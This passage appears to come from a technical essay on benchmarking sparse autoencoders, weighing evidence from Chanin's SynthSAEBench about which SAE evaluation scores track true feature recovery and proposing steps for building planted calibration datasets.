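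SCR's instability on other planted datasets is weaker evidence than Chanin suggests. Its rank correlation with GT-MCC was +0.90 on data with more variable strengths and −0.10 on data with more frequent features, and Chanin considers this swing too large to be noise. But each figure comes from only five SAEs. When there is no real relationship, a rank correlation over n items has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five items. The correlation of −0.64 over 35 SAEs is much harder to explain as noise.

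Probing performed best, with two reservations. When the classifier could use 16 features, its accuracy on single planted features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so probing at that setting doesn't distinguish a mediocre dictionary from a good one. Chanin also counted a test as successful if it tracked either GT-MCC or F1, and probing with 16 features had a correlation of −0.22 with F1.

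One control shows that probing and explanation scores test only the encoder, so a good result on them is no evidence that the directions are right. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE, so that every feature was active on the same inputs as before but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. Probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the factual editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

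Even the better tests often failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The tests broadly agreed on how to rank four very different SAEs (average rank correlation 0.44), but not the four similar ones (0.08). Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, yet it also favoured MP-SAEs on planted data, so a precise measure can still rank dictionaries by something other than how well they recover the true features.

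PW-MCC was not among the measures Chanin tested.

### What planted features and labels leave open

Every planted dataset is built on the hypothesis that internal states are sparse sums of fixed directions, and that hypothesis is itself in doubt. Success on planted data shows that a method or measure works if the hypothesis is true, but not that the hypothesis is true of a language model. Llama, for example, represents years and temperatures along curves, and SynthSAEBench contains no equivalent structure.

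Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failure is more informative than success, because a method that fails when the hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real network. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect more realistic data to be harder. Both arguments assume that planted data are easier than real data, but that depends on the settings. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. For 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.09, so an SAE could fail in the first space and succeed in the second. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list as a limitation of their benchmark.

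SynthSAEBench offers evidence that its data are realistic, since SAEs behave on them much as they do on language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but score well on SAEBench. But Chanin then uses SynthSAEBench to decide which SAEBench scores to trust. This is partly circular, so the agreement between the two benchmarks supports each of them less than it first appears to.

Using labels avoids the assumption about sparse sums but requires another, that people have named the variables the network uses. A classifier can detect tense in an internal state even if no later layer uses it. If an SAE has no feature for tense, it may have missed one, or the network may divide verbs differently. Labels also cover only what somebody thought to label. Mueller and colleagues' test covered four simple concepts in formulaic sentences. Chanin mentions tests by Karvonen and co-workers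 on models of chess and Othello, where the labels are positions on the board. These labels are safer because a model can hardly predict legal moves without tracking the pieces, but it may still encode the board in terms no player would use.

### Choosing a calibration set

The conflict over Matryoshka SAEs shows that a ranking from one planted dataset may not hold at a different width. The calibration set should therefore resemble the case where the measure will be used.

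1. Copy what is measurable on the real network, including the number of dimensions, the typical length of the internal states, the width and sparsity of the SAE, and how often its features are active. SynthSAEBench matches the dimensions and lengths of Pythia-160M, so it's a better starting point for that model than for a large one.
2. Vary what nobody can measure, such as the number of true features, their correlations and the depth of the hierarchy, and trust only the conclusions that hold throughout. This is affordable for moderate sizes. SynthSAEBench's generator produces 200 million samples in about 11 minutes with 16,384 features, and in about eight hours with a million.
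3. Plant the mistakes that the measure might miss. For PW-MCC, this means features that usually occur together, and SAEs that may use too few features at once.
4. Train the same SAE on the planted data and on the real network, then compare everything that doesn't require the truth: explained variance, the frequencies of the features, the cosines within a dictionary and the agreement between runs. If two runs agree at 0.99 on the planted data and at 0.8 on the network, the planted data are too easy.
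5. Add dictionaries whose rank is certain, such as the true one, a random one and one with shuffled directions. A measure that puts any of them in the wrong place needs an explanation before anyone uses it.
6. Score enough dictionaries, and make them about as similar as the ones the measure will have to compare. Five are too few for a rank correlation, and a measure that separates very different SAEs may be useless for close variants.
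7. Repeat the test on the real network with labelled concepts, choosing the features on one dataset and scoring them on another where the concepts are uncorrelated. If the claim is about editing the network, score the edits too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have already trained five seeds of every SAE. Comparing the seeds with one another and with the planted features would show whether agreement between runs, as measured by PW-MCC, ranks the SAEs correctly. They would first need to add stronger correlations between features. At a typical correlation of 0.05, separate runs are unlikely to make the same mistakes outside the hierarchy, so PW-MCC would probably look more trustworthy than it is on real text.
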